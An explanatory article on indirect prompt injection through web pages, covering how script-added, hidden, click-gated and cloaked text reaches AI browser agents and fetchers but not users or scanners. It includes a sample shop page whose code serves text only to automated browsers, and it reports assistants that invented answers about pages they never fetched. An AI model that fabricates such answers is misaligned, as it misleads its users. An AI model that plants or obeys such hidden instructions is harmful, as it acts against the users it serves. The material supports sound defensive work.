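# Hidden instructions for AI agents in web content that depends on scripts, clicks or who is visiting

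## How a web page becomes text that an AI agent reads

In an indirect prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in content, such as an email, a document or a web page, that an AI system reads while doing a task for someone else. Web pages have become a pressing case because language models now act on what they read there. Since 2025, companies including OpenAI, Perplexity and Google have released browsers in which a model opens pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf, often in accounts the user is already logged in to. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025), written for Google's Chrome security team, called indirect prompt injection the primary new threat to all such browsers.

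A web page complicates the attack because a person, an AI agent and a security scanner (software that checks pages for harmful content) can open the same address and get different text. The server sends a file, the browser runs the programs inside it, and the result can depend on what the visitor does and who the visitor seems to be. An attacker can therefore put an instruction in text that only the agent receives.

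### Instructions inside someone else's text

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. It describes a recruiter whose software instructs a language model to score whether a CV meets the job's requirements, then pastes in the CV. One applicant has added hidden text instructing the model to approve the CV for interview. If the model follows that instruction, the applicant has influenced a system they can't access.

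Older software can prevent this kind of mix-up. For example, a database can receive a command separately from its data (a parameterised query), and it will then never run the data as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it receives the user's request and the text of a web page in one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts the next token from that sequence.

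Developers label each part of the model's input, for example as a user's message or as the output of a tool such as a page download, and train the model to follow the user's instructions and treat the page only as information. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether the model's internal activity reflects these labels. They wrapped identical copies of ordinary web text in different labels and trained a simple classifier to tell from that activity which label a copy carried. Since the words never varied, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. They then applied it to text whose style didn't match its label. The classifier mostly identified text that sounded like a user's message as a user's message, even when it was labelled as tool output. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose with this confusion,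 from 2% where the classifier measured the least to 70% where it measured the most. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly rates labels and warnings as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

Training has nevertheless made some models much harder to fool. The Decoder reported that attacks on Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in 2026, failed in all 129 browser scenarios the company tried. On a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's system card for the model lists prompt injection among the areas where agentic safety improved most. If a 2% rate carried over to live pages, it would still be useful to an attacker whose page draws thousands of agents, though the risk to any one user would be small.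 These tests also measure only whether a model follows an instruction it has received. The page and the software that reads it determine whether the instruction reaches the model at all.

An agent that follows a planted instruction acts with its user's authority. Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, calls such an agent a "confused deputy", the security term for a privileged program that an outsider tricks into misusing its privileges. Although plain text on a page cannot send a network request itself, it can lead an agent to send one from inside the user's account.

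### One page load, in order

When someone opens a shop's product page in an ordinary browser, the browser looks up the server's numerical address, opens a connection (now usually encrypted) and sends a request. *Populating the page*, an article on MDN, Mozilla's reference site for web developers, describes this sequence. The request includes headers, short lines of information that typically give the browser's name and version, its preferred languages and any cookies from earlier visits. The server also sees the network address the request came from, and it can use any of this information to choose its reply.

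The server's reply contains the page source, which is the HTML before any script has changed it. HTML is text with tags that mark elements such as headings, links and images. The browser reads the source and builds the DOM (document object model), its live, structured copy of the page. When the browser reaches a script, a program usually written in JavaScript, it normally pauses to run it before continuing. Developers can mark a script to load in the background instead.

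Scripts can add, rewrite or delete paragraphs in the DOM and request more material from other servers. A few seconds after the page opens, the DOM may hold sentences that are not in the page source. Most of this is routine, since shops load reviews this way and advertising networks load advertisements. Iqbal cites measurements that found third parties on 92% of pages, and 66 third parties on the median site among the top thousand. About half of websites display content that they did not load themselves, because one third party brings in another. A site's operator may therefore not know all the text on its own page. In an account of its defences for browser agents, Anthropic counts every advertisement and dynamically loaded script as a possible carrier of malicious instructions.

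The browser keeps an accessibility tree alongside the DOM. This tree is a simplified description of the page for screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind users. It gives the name, role and state of each heading, link, button and text field. The browser updates the tree together with the DOM.

Rules in a styling language called CSS then set the colours, sizes and positions of elements, and can also hide them. An element with the rule `display:none` stays in the DOM, but the browser leaves it out of the render tree, the structure from which it computes the picture. An element with `visibility:hidden` stays in the render tree because it still takes up space, but that space is blank. The browser next calculates where everything goes (layout) and fills in the pixels (paint). White text on a white background goes through all these stages but is unreadable on the screen. When a late image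 or a script changes the page, the browser repeats the layout and painting.

*TimeWarp* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, shows three of the resulting forms side by side for an early design of the Wikipedia home page. The HTML contains many tags, attributes and identifying numbers. The accessibility tree reduces the same content to entries such as a heading named HomePage and a link named RecentChanges. The screenshot shows a plain page of prose below a row of links.

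### Where each reader takes its text

A fetcher is a tool that downloads a page and passes its text to a model, usually without running the page's scripts. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Web fetch tool* describes one. The model picks an address that has already appeared in the conversation, and the tool retrieves the text there and adds it to the model's input. As of June 2026, the tool did not support sites that JavaScript renders dynamically, so its text came from the page source.

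Fetchers generally do not apply the styling either. Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, tested this on a fake council page about bin collections, which listed a subscription at £52. Saxton put six instructions for AI assistants on the page, including one to say that the subscription was free. They were in an HTML comment, a `display:none` block, white text on white, the description attached to an image, a one-pixel element and a visible note. The text extractor dropped the comment and the image description but returned the other four as ordinary page text, indistinguishable from the collection days. This was one person's trial on one page, but the mechanism is general, because a program that does not process the styling cannot tell what it hides. A fetcher can therefore miss text that scripts would have added and also receive text that a person would not see.

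A browser agent is an AI system that operates a real browser, so scripts run and the agent can click, scroll and type. The browser is sometimes headless, meaning it runs without a visible window. Browser agents differ in which form of the page they give the model. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) gives Browser Use, an open-source framework, as an example of an agent that works from the DOM. Browser Use controls the Chromium browser, parses the HTML and uses a language model to choose each next step.

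The raw DOM is bulky. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025), which draws on a year of running a commercial agent, shows a form field labelled "Total Weight (kg)" that takes more than 100 lines of HTML but two short entries in the accessibility tree. This compactness is much of the tree's appeal to developers. Playwright, a browser automation tool, gives a model snapshots of the tree so that the model doesn't need vision.

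Vardanyan's form field also contains harmless text that a person does not see. The form's developer attached the words "Required question" to an asterisk because the symbol alone would not tell screen reader users that the question is required. An agent reads those words, while a person looking at the screen sees only the asterisk. The accessibility tree can also be incomplete, because many sites leave buttons unlabelled and some put help text at the end of the page without linking it to the field it explains.

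A screenshot comes closest to what the user sees. It leaves out text under `display:none`, as well as anything below the visible part of the page until the agent scrolls. *Build agent-friendly websites*, a Google guide by Kulikowski and More, describes screenshots as slow and costly for a model to analyse, and adds that modern agents combine them with the DOM and the accessibility tree. Such an agent may read hidden text from the DOM or the accessibility tree even when the screenshot doesn't show it. Whether this happens depends largely on the software that passes the page to the model. OpenAI's sample code for reading page text, for example, gets the rendered text from the browser, which excludes a `display:none` block but would still include white-on-white text.

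Some agents are deliberately given less of a page than their users see. Parker describes a design in which Chrome withholds embedded frames from the model when their source is unrelated to the task, so the agent does not receive a banner advertisement that the user sees. This does not filter out content that a third party's script writes directly into the main page, which, as Iqbal points out, the browser treats as the site's own. Once software has converted the page into one long text, an outside advertisement and the shop's checkout button both appear in it as plain words.

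### Three conditions, and a page that keeps changing

Script-dependent text is present only after the page's JavaScript has run, so a browser agent can read it but a typical fetcher cannot. A scanner that checks only the downloaded page source will also miss the text, although it may find the script that produces it.

Text can also be interaction-gated, meaning that a person sees it only after clicking, hovering or opening a collapsed element. OpenAI's documentation includes a harmless example, a fictional parcel page that says an order is ready and has a panel labelled "Show pickup details". A model working from screenshots has to click the panel to get the locker number and pickup code. Both are in the page's HTML from the start, so a program reading the source would find them without clicking. On other pages, the click runs a script that requests the text from a server, and the text isn't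 in the page in any form until then.

The remaining condition is who the visitor appears to be. Showing different visitors different content at the same address on this basis is called cloaking. The server can do it when the request arrives, using the headers and network address, or a script can do it later by examining the browser. Both methods rely on a fingerprint, the set of technical and behavioural signs by which the site recognises a kind of visitor. If the server does the sorting, it never sends the agent's version to the user's computer, so a user who inspects the page source won't find it. A page can also combine conditions, for instance with a script that waits for a click and then checks the type of browser.

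Time bears on all three, because a page can change after someone has read it. Anthropic's fetcher keeps stored copies of pages, so a model may be reading a version that the site has since replaced. In a browser agent the delay lies between looking and acting. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, show this on the Forbes home page, where an advertisement can slide over the spot that the agent has already decided to click. They write *s_c* for the state of the page when the agent checks it and *s_u* for its state when the agent acts, and let Bind(*a*, *s*) stand for whatever action *a* refers to in state *s*. The agent is vulnerable when

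*s_c* ≠ *s_u* and Bind(*a*, *s_c*) ≠ Bind(*a*, *s_u*),

which is to say that the page has changed and the same click now lands on something else. The interval often lasts seconds, because the model needs that long to choose its next step. Jiang and colleagues tested ten popular open-source agents and found the weakness widespread.

Their attacks work without planted instructions and require only that the page change at the wrong moment. But the same delay undermines any check for planted instructions, since new text can appear after a page passes inspection. OpenAI's sample code for the parcel page makes a small allowance for late changes by checking the panel's position again just before the click, in case the page has moved since approval.

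The security question is whether an agent can receive an instruction that its user, or a scanner checking the page, does not. The user relies on what the page displays on screen. A scanner might read only the page source, run the scripts without clicking anything, or connect from a network address that the attacker recognises. Answering the question for a particular page requires a record of what the agent, user and scanner each received, when they received it and what they had clicked by then.

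## One example page and what each reader receives

A small made-up shop page shows how scripts, clicks and the visitor's identity decide who receives what. The page sells a kettle and contains eight marker codes, which are random strings that test whether a given reader received a given part of the page. A model can't guess such a string, so if it repeats one, that part of the page must have reached it. The codes are harmless, but each stands in a place where an attacker could put an instruction:

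1. an ordinary paragraph
2. a paragraph in the page source that a script deletes on load
3. a visible paragraph that a script adds on load
4. a paragraph that a script adds but styles as invisible
5. a paragraph inside a collapsed panel
6. text that the browser requests from the server only after a click
7. a tooltip that a script creates when the mouse moves over some words
8. a paragraph that a script adds only if the browser reports that software is controlling it

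### The page and its script

The server sends this HTML:

```html
<p>Blue kettle, 1.7 litres. K1-48QX</p>
<p id="old">K2-T7RC</p>
<details>
  <summary>Delivery</summary>
  <p>K5-9WDM</p>
</details>
<button id="reviews">Show reviews</button>
<span id="size">Size guide</span>
<div id="more"></div>
<script src="shop.js"></script>
```

The `details` element is HTML's standard collapsible panel, and `summary` is the line that stays visible while the panel is closed. The last line loads a script from a separate file:

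```js
const get = id => document.getElementById(id);
function add(text, style = "") {
  const p = document.createElement("p");
  p.textContent = text;
  p.style = style;
  get("more").append(p);
}
get("old").remove();                          // code 2
add("K3-M2HV");                               // code 3
add("K4-6ZPL", "display:none");               // code 4
get("reviews").onclick = async () =>
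  add(await (await fetch("reviews.txt")).text()); // code 6
get("size").onmouseover = () => add("K7-X3JB");   // code 7
if (navigator.webdriver) add("K8-R5NE");      // code 8
```

The function `add` creates a paragraph and attaches it to the end of the page. Code 6 is in `reviews.txt` on the server, not in either file, and the page doesn't load it until someone presses the button.

The script is in its own file because the text of a script written directly into the page would be part of both the source and the DOM. A tool that copied everything would then pick up codes 3, 4, 7 and 8 without running the script.

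### Which codes arrive

The table assumes that each reader reads the page after the script has finished and that the whole page fits on one screen. The agents use a browser that software launched to read the page, while the person uses an ordinary browser with a mouse. A dagger (†) marks a cell that depends on the tool.

| Code | Fetcher that skips scripts | Agent reading the whole DOM | Agent reading the accessibility tree | Agent using screenshots | Person who clicks nothing |
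|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ordinary paragraph | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Deleted on load | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| 3. Added, visible | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Added, invisible | No | Yes † | No | No | No |
| 5. In a collapsed panel | Yes | Yes † | After a click † | After a click | No |
| 6. Requested on a click | No | After a click | After a click | After a click | No |
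| 7. Tooltip | No | After a hover | After a hover | After a hover | After a hover |
| 8. Automated browsers only | No | Yes † | Yes † | Yes † | No |

The fetcher's column includes only codes 1, 2 and 5 because the page source contains no others. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) found that commercial fetchers behave this way with codes of the same kind.

Only the fetcher receives code 2, because a script deletes the paragraph containing it when the page loads. Ordinary sites often delete text this way, such as a "Loading" message, a request to switch on JavaScript, or a plain menu that a script replaces with an interactive one. A person might glimpse the paragraph if the browser paints the page before the script runs. The script then removes it from the DOM, and so from the accessibility tree and the screen. Suppose someone asks a chat assistant to summarise the kettle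 page, gets an odd answer and opens the page to find out why. The page looks normal, and the browser's element inspector doesn't show the paragraph either, because it displays the current DOM. Only the "view source" command, which shows the HTML that the server sent, would reveal it.

Code 3 is the reverse case, since every reader except the fetcher receives it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) gives a real example from crawlers that collect training text for language models. Static HTML captures of pages with advertising slots contained empty placeholders and the code that runs the advertising auction. A crawler that loaded pages in a headless browser captured the advertisements.

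For code 4, "reading the DOM" can mean two different operations. A program can read an element's `textContent`, which ignores styling, or its `innerText`, which MDN's *HTMLElement* page describes as roughly what a user would get by selecting the text and copying it. For the kettle page as a whole, `textContent` includes code 4 but `innerText` does not. However, if an element is itself not rendered, its `innerText` is the same as its `textContent`. A tool that reads the page one paragraph at a time can therefore collect code 4 even if it uses `innerText`.

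The accessibility tree does not contain code 4, because `display:none` removes an element from the tree as well as from the screen. *Examples of Included in the accessibility tree*, from the web standards body W3C, shows this with a heading. Vitest, a testing tool, also leaves such text out of its snapshots of the tree, according to its documentation.

Code 5 is in the source and the DOM from the start, but it is inside a closed panel. Under the HTML standard (WHATWG, *Interactive elements*), a `details` element without the `open` attribute shows only its summary, so only the word "Delivery" is visible to a person or in a screenshot. Playwright's *Snapshot testing* gives an example of the accessibility tree for a closed panel, which also lists only the summary.

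That accessibility-tree cell has a dagger because of how browsers hide the panel's contents. Chrome applies the hiding style inside a private part of the DOM that belongs to the browser, and Arhar (2022) points out in *Intent to Prototype* that scripts in the page can't see it there. Some agent tools build their own simplified tree by running a script that checks each element's styles. Such a script could find no hiding style on the paragraph inside the panel and report it as visible text. A tool that relies on `innerText` may make the opposite mistake and omit code 5.

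Codes 6 and 7 do not exist in the browser until someone acts. An agent that presses "Show reviews" usually gets the new text automatically, because most of Playwright's tools return a fresh snapshot of the tree after each action, according to Playwright's *Snapshots* page. If a developer turns this off, the agent has to request the text. The person in the last column clicks nothing, but the tooltip appears if their mouse pointer crosses "Size guide". The tooltip would probably never appear on a phone.

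Code 8 depends on how the browser started. According to MDN's *Navigator* page, `navigator.webdriver` is true in Chrome if software launched the browser with the `--enable-automation` or `--headless` switch, or with a remote debugging port of 0. In Firefox, it is true if software turned on Marionette, the browser's remote control system. An agent that works inside the user's everyday browser, for instance as an extension, needs none of these settings, and without them the property is false. Shekyan (2017), in *Intent to Implement & Ship*, proposed the property for Chrome so that a cooperating browser could inform a website that software was controlling it. Mozilla's *Bug 1169290*, which added it to Firefox, warned that it was not a foolproof way to detect automation. Sites have other ways to recognise agents, so a "no" for code 8 means only that this check did not detect one.

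### Other ways to hide the same text

The result for code 4 also depends on the style that the page's author picks. If the script had moved the paragraph far off the left edge of the screen instead of using `display:none`, the person and the screenshot would still miss it, but the accessibility tree would include it. W3C's examples contain a heading of exactly this kind. Careful developers use the technique deliberately, and web.dev's *Hiding and updating content*, a guide from Google, gives a ready-made style for text intended only for screen readers:

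```css
.sr-only {
  position: absolute;
  left: -10000px;
  width: 1px;
  height: 1px;
  overflow: hidden;
}
```

Whether an agent then receives the text depends on how its software processes the tree. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes a set-up that drops every element that is off-screen, not displayed or covered by something else. It also drops elements without an identifying number, because the agent could not act on them. Other tools keep off-screen elements, which may let an agent consider a button further down the page without scrolling, as *Whose Agent Are You?* notes. A filter that removes hidden text can therefore also remove legitimate content that the user would have scrolled to.

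Text can be hidden in many other ways. *PhantomLint* (2025), a tool for finding hidden prompts in documents, lists text in the background colour, tiny text, fully transparent text and text underneath an image. All four methods leave the words in the DOM. The paper argues that detection should not depend on knowing the hiding method.

Hidden text can also enter the accessibility tree through a visible element. In another W3C example, a visible heading takes its accessible name from a second heading that has `display:none`. The tree omits the hidden heading but includes its words as the visible heading's name. If the two texts differed, an agent reading the tree would get a different title from the one a person sees on the page.

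A page can just as easily keep text out of the accessibility tree while leaving it on the screen. The attribute `aria-hidden="true"` does this, as MDN's *ARIA* page explains. Developers use it for decoration that would only clutter a screen reader's output. If it were applied to a sentence such as "This kettle has been recalled", an agent that reads only the tree would miss the warning.

Some agent software also adds text. BrowserGym, a research framework for web agents, takes Chrome's accessibility tree and discards elements with no accessible content. *Region4Web* (2026) changes this step to label images and links that have no name with their web addresses from the DOM. The address is useful when a link is only an icon, but a site's owner can put almost any text in the address, which a person looking at the icon would not read.

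*OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, supports screenshots, the accessibility tree, or both as input. Its main results use screenshots alone, because not every application provides a clean tree. On the kettle page with the off-screen style, an agent given the tree as well as screenshots would also receive code 4.

The fetcher's column is the most uniform, but a product's name doesn't reliably show whether it belongs there. *Developer Experience with AI Coding Agents* (2026) examined nine coding agents retrieving software documentation and found that most received only the static HTML. Aider and OpenCode were better equipped to read pages built by scripts. If such a tool runs the kettle page's script, it receives code 3 instead of code 2. GitHub Copilot's requests resembled those of a Chromium browser but skipped the full process of running scripts, so the site's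 owner could wrongly assume that it receives code 3.

### Hidden text as a difference between sets

Office documents have a similar problem. In *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, Li (2026) writes *E*(*f*) for the text that a program extracts from a file *f*, and *H_R*(*f*) for what a person sees when the application *R* displays the file. Li calls any difference between the two an "extraction divergence". Testing ten widely used extractors on Word, Excel and PowerPoint files, Li found 19 places where an extractor could pick up text that a person cannot see and 12 where it could drop visible text.

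A web page needs a slightly wider definition, because the text also depends on the visitor and on what the visitor has done. For each reader, take the set of all passages that the reader has received by a given moment. Call the agent's set *A*, the person's set *P* and the scanner's set *S*. An instruction *x* is hidden from the user if

*x* ∈ *A* and *x* ∉ *P*,

and it also escapes the scanner if

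*x* ∉ *S*.

With the assumptions of the table, and before anyone clicks or hovers, the sets for the kettle page are:

- fetcher: {1, 2, 5}
- agent reading the whole DOM: {1, 3, 4, 5, 8}
- agent reading the accessibility tree: {1, 3, 8}
- agent using screenshots: {1, 3, 8}
- person: {1, 3}

The fetcher receives two codes that the person doesn't, 2 and 5. The agent reading the DOM receives three, 4, 5 and 8, and the other two agents receive only 8. The attacker decides where the instruction goes, so these counts shouldn't be used to rank the readers. An attacker who expects fetchers can put the instruction where code 2 is, and one who expects agents that read the DOM can put it where code 4 is. A company that replaces its fetcher with a browser agent that reads the DOM closes off code 2 but opens itself to codes 4 and 8, so neither kind of reader is safer in general.

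The fetcher also doesn't receive code 3, which the person does. This omission can mislead, although it is not an injection. If a script adds the kettle's current price or an out-of-stock notice, an assistant with a fetcher answers without that information, and the user who opens the page may wonder where the answer came from.

The page hides codes 6 and 7 only from people and programs that do not click or hover. An agent that presses "Show reviews" receives code 6, and so does a person who presses it, but a person who clicks nothing does not. Both codes are therefore poorly hidden from a curious shopper but well hidden from a user who delegated the task to avoid opening the page.

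The table's last column describes a person who opens the page separately, in an ordinary browser. A user watching the agent's own window would see code 8, and also code 6 after the click, but a headless browser has no window to watch.

### What a scanner would need to read

A scanner that reads only the page source finds codes 1, 2 and 5, the same set a fetcher receives. It misses codes 4 and 8, which an agent reading the DOM gets. *In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing for Real-Time Prompt Injection Testing in Agentic AI Browsers* (2025) cites this gap as a reason to test inside a real browser. If the scanner also downloaded `shop.js`, it would find codes 3, 4, 7 and 8, which are written out there. It would still miss code 6 and any text that a script assembles from fragments.

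Running the page in headless Chrome and reading the whole DOM gives {1, 3, 4, 5, 8}. This more elaborate scan misses code 2 because the script deletes the paragraph before the scan reads the page. An organisation whose staff use both fetchers and browser agents would have to check both the source and the finished DOM, which together cover six of the eight codes. To find the other two, the scanner must press buttons and move the mouse, which takes longer and is not always safe, since some buttons place orders.

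Checking whether people can see a piece of text is difficult too. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) studied planted instructions on live sites by loading each page in headless Chrome, waiting 30 seconds for scripts, finding the text in the DOM and looking for signs of concealment such as tiny size, low contrast or an element on top. This method would classify codes 3 and 4 correctly. It would probably classify code 8 as visible to people, because headless Chrome reports automation and the page would then display the code as an ordinary paragraph. Confirming whether people can see it would require a second visit with a browser that does not report automation.

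The set *P* describes what a person could see, which is more than most people read. W3C counts text as visible if it affects any pixel that scrolling can bring onto the screen. An instruction in pale grey small print at the bottom of a long page would therefore not count as hidden, although few users would notice it. For a blind user, the relevant set is close to the accessibility tree, and a screen reader reads aloud off-screen text that a sighted user can't see. Because off-screen text has this legitimate use, a scanner can't treat every passage in *A* but not in *P* as an attack.

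Finally, two readers can receive the same passages and still understand them differently, and comparing the sets of passages they received would not reveal the difference. In one of Li's examples, a spreadsheet cell stores 1,000,000 but is formatted to display it in thousands, so a person sees $1,000 while common extractors return the full number. In another, an attacker moves the text boxes on a slide slightly, which reverses the order in which the model reads them without visibly changing the slide. Web pages allow similar tricks because CSS can display elements in a different order from the source.

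## Tests of whether AI search tools read text added by scripts

The fetcher's column for the kettle page is based on the assumption that the tool does not run scripts. Chen and colleagues tested that assumption on the services of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI between September and November 2026. They set up their own two web servers so they could change any page and read every request. One server was behind the delivery network Cloudflare, and the other was connected directly to the internet. Each test page had a new address containing a tag for the service being tested, which let them match each request in the server's log to the question that caused it.

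The model was nearly always asked to fetch a document and quote a particular code from it. The server computed each code from a secret key, the page's identifier and the code's position on the page. As with the kettle page's marker codes, a correct answer meant that the model had received the part of the page containing the code.

### Five versions of one page

For the script test, Chen and colleagues put five codes on a 4 KB page. The first was always in an ordinary paragraph, as a control. The position of the other four depended on the version:

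| Version | Where the other four codes were | Legible without running a script? | Visible in a browser? | In any service's answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain HTML | Ordinary paragraphs | Yes | Yes | Yes, all three |
| Inline script | Scrambled, in a script inside the page | No | Yes | No |
| External script | Scrambled, in a separate script file | No | Yes | No |
| Data block | Plain text in a script tag, which another script copied into the page | Yes | Yes | No |
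| JSON-LD | Plain text in a script tag | Yes | No | No |

JSON-LD is a format in which sites describe a page to search engines, for example by stating a product's price. Browsers never display it.

Chen and colleagues scrambled the codes by combining each byte of the text with a pseudo-random number, and supplied a short program that reverses the process. A browser runs the program and displays the codes, while a tool that only copies the file gets scrambled text.

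In all three sittings, each service returned all five codes from the plain version but only the control code from the other versions. No fetcher requested the external script file. xAI's fetcher identifies itself as Safari or Chrome on a Mac and sent five to seven page requests per question, so a site owner who saw those requests in a log would probably expect the visitor to run the page's scripts.

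The data block and the JSON-LD need a different explanation, because their codes were readable in the page source. Chen and colleagues infer that the fetchers delete everything inside script tags when they convert HTML to plain text, as such converters commonly do. Anthropic also offers a version of its fetch tool in which the model writes a program to extract the relevant parts of a page, but that version did not recover the codes either. About 40% of the popular home pages that Chen and colleagues checked contained JSON-LD. An attacker targeting these fetchers gains nothing by putting an instruction in JSON-LD, and a scanner that searches the raw source would flag text that the model never receives.

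The deletion remains an inference because Chen and colleagues saw only the request and the answer. A service might instead keep the script's text and discard it later. The evidence that the fetchers don't run external scripts is more direct, since a fetcher can't run a file it never downloads. But both servers had new, unknown domain names, and a service could treat established sites differently.

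A request in the log does not prove that the model received the page. When Chen and colleagues served pages of 1 MB and 2 MB, xAI's fetcher downloaded them in full, but its answers contained only the codes from the first half megabyte. OpenAI's fetcher downloaded Markdown, XML, CSV and Word files but reported that it did not support them. To find out why, Chen and colleagues sent the same 2 KB text with different Content-Type headers, which give a file's format. OpenAI's service answered from the text when it was labeled as HTML or plain text and rejected it when it was labeled as Markdown, XML or CSV.

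### Consumer apps and Google

According to the study's abstract, no service reads content that depends on JavaScript, but the script test covered only the three companies' APIs, through which developers use their models. Chen and colleagues examined consumer apps, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, only to see whether they reuse stored pages and whether they request robots.txt, the file that lists what automated visitors may read on a site.

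The researchers left Google out of the tests on their own servers because its tool behaved too erratically. With one Gemini model, the tool downloaded whole pages and then reported an error. With another, no requests reached the server for weeks, and then the tool began to work without any change to the server.

The evidence for the apps comes from people in search marketing who want to know whether assistants can read their clients' sites. Search Engine World's *Do AI Assistants Actually Render Your JavaScript when Grounding?*, by Andre Alpar, describes a test of twelve assistants in the first half of 2026. Each assistant received its own secret address. The page source contained a false reference number, which an external script replaced with the true number after requesting it from the server. The true number was in neither the page source nor the script file, so an assistant could report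 it only if something had run the script. The server also logged the script's request.

Writesonic's *AI Crawler Study* reports a test from March 2026 by a company that sells tools for tracking brands in AI answers. Its page had 62 markers in different places, and its staff asked six assistants which ones they found. The results disagree for two assistants:

| Service | Search Engine World (apps) | Writesonic (apps) | Chen and colleagues (APIs) |
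|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | No scripts | No scripts | No scripts |
| Anthropic (Claude) | No scripts | No scripts | No scripts |
| Google (Gemini) | No scripts | No scripts | Not tested |
| xAI (Grok) | Ran the script, but the answer ignored it | Ran scripts | No scripts |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | Downloaded the script but did not run it | Ran scripts | Not tested |
| DeepSeek | Ran the script | Ran scripts | Not tested |
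| Perplexity, Meta AI | No scripts | Not tested | Not tested |
| Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, ERNIE | Ran the script | Not tested | Not tested |

Both app tests provide weaker evidence than the API study. Alpar gave each assistant only one prompt. Writesonic's markers were words with a number, such as MAPLE_01, so a model that had read one marker might produce the next without reading it. The two tests still agree with each other and with the API study on ChatGPT and Claude. Resoneo's *AI Search crawler test results*, from a search consultancy, matches Writesonic's results for all six assistants.

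The results for Copilot may differ because the two pages loaded their text differently. Writesonic found that Copilot read text that a script added within about half a second, but performed badly when the script had to request the text from a server, as Alpar's did. This doesn't fully explain the difference, because a browser that ran Alpar's script should at least have sent the request, and the log contains none. Copilot's browser may block such requests.

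Grok's API and app may use different fetchers, or xAI may have changed its fetcher between spring and autumn. In Alpar's log, Grok also downloaded the page from many machines at once, and one of them ran the script, but the answer still contained the false number. A service can therefore have two versions of a page while answering one question, and an outsider can't predict which one the model will use.

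Even the assistants that run scripts wait only a few seconds for text to appear. In Writesonic's test, DeepSeek picked up text that appeared within two seconds and Grok within three, but no assistant received text that appeared after five. None scrolled down, so every answer missed text that loads only when a visitor scrolls down the page.

### What the vendors state

Anthropic still lists the lack of JavaScript support in a newer version of its fetch tool's documentation, which matches the tests. OpenAI documents the names and network addresses of its automated visitors and warns that robots.txt rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User, which opens pages in response to a user's question. OpenAI's document does not cover whether any of these visitors runs scripts, so a site owner or security team has to rely on outside tests.

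Advanced Web Ranking's *Trust the Log, Not the Chatbot* quotes an interview in which Martin Splitt of Google said that Gemini uses the same rendering service as Googlebot, the crawler for Google's search index. This seems to contradict the table. According to the article, the rendering happens when Googlebot visits a page for the index. If a user later asks Gemini about the page, the answer can draw on that rendered text. If the page is new to Google, Gemini has to download it on the spot and gets only the source.

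Consistent with this account, Chen and colleagues cite Google documentation for a tool that reads a page from an index cache if Google has indexed it and fetches it live otherwise. In an October 2025 experiment by the company searchVIU, which Advanced Web Ranking also describes, Gemini was the only one of five systems to report a price added by a script, perhaps because Google had already indexed the page. Tests with secret addresses can't detect reading from the cache, so their "no scripts" result for Gemini applies only to pages that Google has not yet visited.

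The belief that AI companies' software skips scripts goes back to measurements by Vercel, a web hosting company, in late 2024. Vercel counted 569 million requests in one month from GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler for training data, and 370 million from Anthropic's crawler, and found that neither ran JavaScript. According to Adobe's *Make your AEM content visible to AI*, about 11.5% of requests from ChatGPT's crawler and 23.8% of those from Claude's were for script files, but the crawlers did not run them. These crawlers mostly collect pages in bulk. Chen and colleagues instead tested fetchers that visit one page to answer one question, and those fetchers requested no script files.

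### An empty page and no error

Many sites send a page source that contains little more than a menu, a footer and a script that loads everything else. Developers call this an app shell. The server returns status code 200, which means success, because it sent the page source without an error.

Zhang (2026), in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, measured how often a successful download lacks the page's main content. Zhang used both a simple downloader and a headless browser to fetch pages from popular sites, pages that sites recommend to AI tools, and sources cited in a question-answering dataset. A language model then classified the fetched content. It labelled as unusable 20.9% of the pages that the downloader received with status 200. A closer review of a sample suggested that the labels were somewhat too strict, lowering the estimate for one part of the data from 25.5% to 20.0%.

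Shells and pages with much of their content missing were the largest group of failures on popular sites. Other failures included bot checks, block pages and home pages that the server sent in place of a missing article. To catch partial losses, Zhang calculated a retention score *r* by averaging the share of the rendered page's sentences that were also in the download and the share of its numerical facts that were. Zhang counted a page with *r* below 0.5 as unusable.

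An agent could in principle recognise a shell by reading it. Zhang had Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, classify pages from their downloaded text. It correctly identified only a third of the 48 shells in the reviewed sample and labelled most of the rest as real content. A shell can look like real content because its menu, footer and perhaps the word "Loading" are genuine parts of the site. Flagging pages with little text caught 88% of the shells.

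Zhang did not test how commercial agents behave after receiving a shell, and other evidence on this is limited. In one favourable case, rhyannonjoy gave Claude a long programming tutorial whose code samples were in tabs filled by a script (*Key Findings for Claude’s Web Fetch Tool, Claude-interpreted*). Claude received the title, a notice and a placeholder for a menu, and correctly explained that the samples were missing because the fetch tool does not run JavaScript.

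Firecrawl, which sells a competing tool, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 correctly answered 10% of questions about JavaScript-rendered pages with Anthropic's fetcher and 90% with Firecrawl's. The score does not distinguish between admitting that the content was missing and inventing an answer. Anthropic lists error codes for failed requests and unsupported file types, among others, but none for a page that arrives without its content, so the model has to detect the missing content itself.

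Some assistants invent answers about pages they haven't retrieved. Search Engine World's *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants* describes a June 2026 experiment in which Alpar asked twelve assistants about a page reviewing a made-up brand of earbuds. Meta AI and Copilot never requested the page. Meta AI wrote a buying guide anyway, and Copilot recommended a real product with a similar name.

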